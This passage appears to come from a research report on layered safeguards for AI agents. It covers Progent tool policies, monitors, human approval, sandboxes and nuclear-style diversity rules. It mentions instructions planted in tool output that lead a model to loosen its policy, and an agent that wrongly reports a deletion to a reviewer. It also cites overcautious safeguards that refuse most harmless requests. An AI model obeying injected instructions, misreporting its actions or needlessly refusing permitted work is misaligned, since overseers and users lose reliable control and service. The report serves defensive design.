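*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the agent's tool calls directly. A Progent policy lists the tools and arguments the current task needs. It might, for instance, permit Slack messages only to "alice". A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) then determines whether a change would permit any new call. Progent applies a change automatically if it only narrows the policy, and otherwise asks for approval.

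Instructions planted in a tool's output can lead the language model to relax the policy, a weakness that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes and the solver addresses. The paper also points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers.

On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved the agent's usefulness. But in that test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well the language model wrote the policies, not the solver's guarantee. GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote its policies, so the agent and the policies shared any gaps in that model's knowledge.

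The results for other agents are weak evidence of a correlation. Progent removed about 97% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o but about 93% of those on Claude Sonnet 4, which resists more attacks on its own (6.8% succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it). If the model's own resistance and Progent's rules failed independently, Progent would remove the same share from both models. Some attacks may be hard for both safeguards to stop, but the attack success rates on Claude are too low to support a firm conclusion.

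Yang found no measurement of how the failures of CaMeL, FIDES or Progent relate to those of other layers. They probably miss different attacks than a monitor does, because a persuasive email might mislead a monitor but can't change a label or a list of permitted recipients. They can fail when labels are wrong, policies are too broad or people approve actions carelessly, and careless approvals also weaken ordinary permission prompts.

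### Is a human approver another layer?

Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure doesn't show how often users missed dangerous ones. But people who approve nearly everything become less careful, and Anthropic reports that this approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch. Anthropic's paid testers also stopped very few of the dangerous commands that the monitor allowed.

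Adding a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer needed approval for most actions inside the boundary. If every harmful request still produced a prompt, harmful requests would make up about six times as large a share of the prompts users see, which should help users pay attention. However, users can approve exceptions to the sandbox, so one careless approval can defeat both the sandbox and the user's review.

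A human reviewer's miss rate depends partly on the other layers, because they determine how many cases the reviewer sees. A monitor that refers too many harmless actions tires the reviewer, who then approves more of the harmful ones. A test of reviewers who see ten cases a day therefore won't predict how they perform when they see several hundred.

Relying on the same information ties safeguards together more closely. Suppose an agent misreads a path and wrongly reports that it is about to delete temporary files. A reviewer who reads only that summary will probably approve the deletion, however alert they are. The approval dialogs that showed a link's name but not its destination had the same defect. The reviewer is a separate check only if they can see the resolved path, the real recipient or the list of affected files, supplied by software that doesn't rely on the agent's account.

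The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts a human operator as a diverse backup to a digital system only if the operator has enough time to act and a human-factors evaluation shows that the action is feasible and reliable. The operator's displays and controls must also be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the system they back up, and the controls should connect downstream of the equipment that may have failed. By that standard, a stop button that sends the agent a message is a poor backup, and one that revokes the agent's credentials is much better.

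A reviewer's expertise also affects whether safeguards fail together. Anthropic expects many Claude Code users to understand shell commands, but doesn't expect this of office workers who use Claude Cowork. A reviewer who can't judge a command has to rely on someone else's explanation, which is often the agent's.

In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy changes needed human approval, and no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion of it. The reviewers had a specific list of permissions to inspect. A busy user might do worse, but the results suggest that human review can be a useful layer when requests are few and specific.

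### When a weaker layer is worth more

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues that researchers should often prefer a safety technique that fails under different conditions than existing techniques do, even if an alternative fails less often but shares more of their failure conditions. The paper is about techniques for training safe AI systems, but the argument applies equally to safeguards around agents.

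Their example compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. But if only a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, they fail together just over 1% of the time, which is no better than the single technique.

The argument is stronger when a developer is choosing one more layer, because the new layer's value depends on how many of the existing stack's misses it stops. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding a second monitor that misses 5%, with a correlation (φ) of 0.43 between the two monitors' misses, lowers the miss rate to 3.3%. An independent layer would do better as long as it missed fewer than 33% of harmful actions, a limit more than six times the second monitor's miss rate.

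Yang's data provide a direct test. With referrals counted as misses, the four possible stacks of three monitors let through 98 harmful actions in total, counting an action again for each stack that missed it. Yang then added one more layer to each stack:

| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Share of the 98 misses that it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule layer | 13.9% | 86 (88%) |
| The remaining monitor | 13.3% on average | 22 (22%) |
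| Short blocklist | 85.7% | 9 (9%) |

The rule layer and the fourth monitor were about equally accurate, but the rule layer stopped nearly four times as many of the remaining harmful actions. A fully independent layer could have missed up to 78% of harmful actions and still matched the fourth monitor. The blocklist missed more than 78% and stopped fewer of the remaining actions overall than the fourth monitor did, though in one stack it stopped at least two while the fourth monitor stopped none.

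These figures support Dung and Mai within limits. A layer can be much weaker than a monitor and still be the better addition, but it can't be arbitrarily weak. The rule layer also did far worse on unfamiliar kinds of action, so developers would have to repeat the comparison on the actions their own agents take.

Dung and Mai also checked seven training methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three methods that fit easily into current practice (training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision) share five of the seven conditions. They call the analysis exploratory. Counting shared conditions can mislead, because a single condition could cause most of the failures.

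### What diversity costs

Diverse layers can produce more false alarms. If two layers each wrongly block 4% of harmless actions, together they block 4% when their false alarms coincide and 7.8% when they are independent. Dung and Mai's ten techniques would block 9.6% of harmless actions if each wrongly blocked 1% independently. In an extreme case, a chat model's seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless requests.

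A false alarm can also cause harm directly. The NRC asks reviewers to consider safety systems that act when they shouldn't, and warns that a partial response falsely reported as successful may take longer to correct than no response at all. An agent's safeguard could create a similar problem if it blocked the second half of a database migration after the first half had deleted the old tables.

Every new layer, such as Anthropic's custom network proxy, also needs maintenance and contains code that can fail. Someone has to update FIDES's labels or a rule layer's patterns whenever the agent gets a new tool. Bishop warns that if two teams work from different specifications, the specifications may not be equivalent.

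The money for a second layer could instead go into testing one layer thoroughly. Bishop considers a pair of programs in which either can trigger a shutdown. If each independently has a 90% chance of containing no faults, there is a 1% chance that both contain a fault, compared with 10% for a single program. Spending the second program's budget on testing the first would do as well only if it raised the first program's chance of being fault-free from 90% to 99%. That may be realistic for a short, simple check. Bishop also argues that diversity gives the most confidence when faults are already rare, so it can add to careful quality control but not replace it.

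The NRC accepts testing as an alternative to diversity only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change of operating mode. A switch that turns off all network access might come close to meeting this standard. A path check that accepts arbitrary text has too many inputs to test, although a mathematical proof could cover them all. Neither exhaustive testing nor proof is realistic for a model monitor, so a monitor needs a different kind of layer behind it.

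### What regulators require of independent safeguards

NRC's guidance for digital reactor systems gives specific conditions for treating two parts of a system as diverse:

- Each part must be able to perform the safety function alone.
- The parts must not share power supplies, memory or communication links whose failure could disable that function.
- They must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both.
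- Regular checks must confirm that each part still works.

Many agent stacks would not easily meet the condition on tools. If one coding agent writes both the permission check and the sandbox's configuration, it is a shared engineering tool, and its mistakes can affect both layers. The same is true of a single script that installs both from one settings file.

NRC has become more flexible about how plant owners address shared failures. In 2023 its commissioners approved a policy that lets owners use risk estimates to justify their defences, and some can do without a second automatic system. Owners still have to analyse the shared failure. OpenAI has called for multiple independent controls, and conditions like NRC's would turn that call into a test that a developer could pass or fail.

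Preckshot also provides a way to examine a stack without knowing φ. The analyst divides the system into blocks so that a fault inside one can't spread to the others. Two programs on one computer usually count as a single block, because their separation depends on the operating system. The analyst then assumes that all identical blocks fail at once, in the most harmful credible way, and works out what protection remains.

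A developer can work out in an afternoon which of Claude Code's safeguards would remain after a given failure. If every Claude model misjudges an action, the permission rules still apply, and so does the sandbox if it is on. If the user is deceived, only the boundaries that the user can't change remain. If the main Claude Code program fails, all four layers can fail with it, leaving only what the developer placed outside that program, such as a company firewall, backups on another system, or a credential that can read the database but not delete it.
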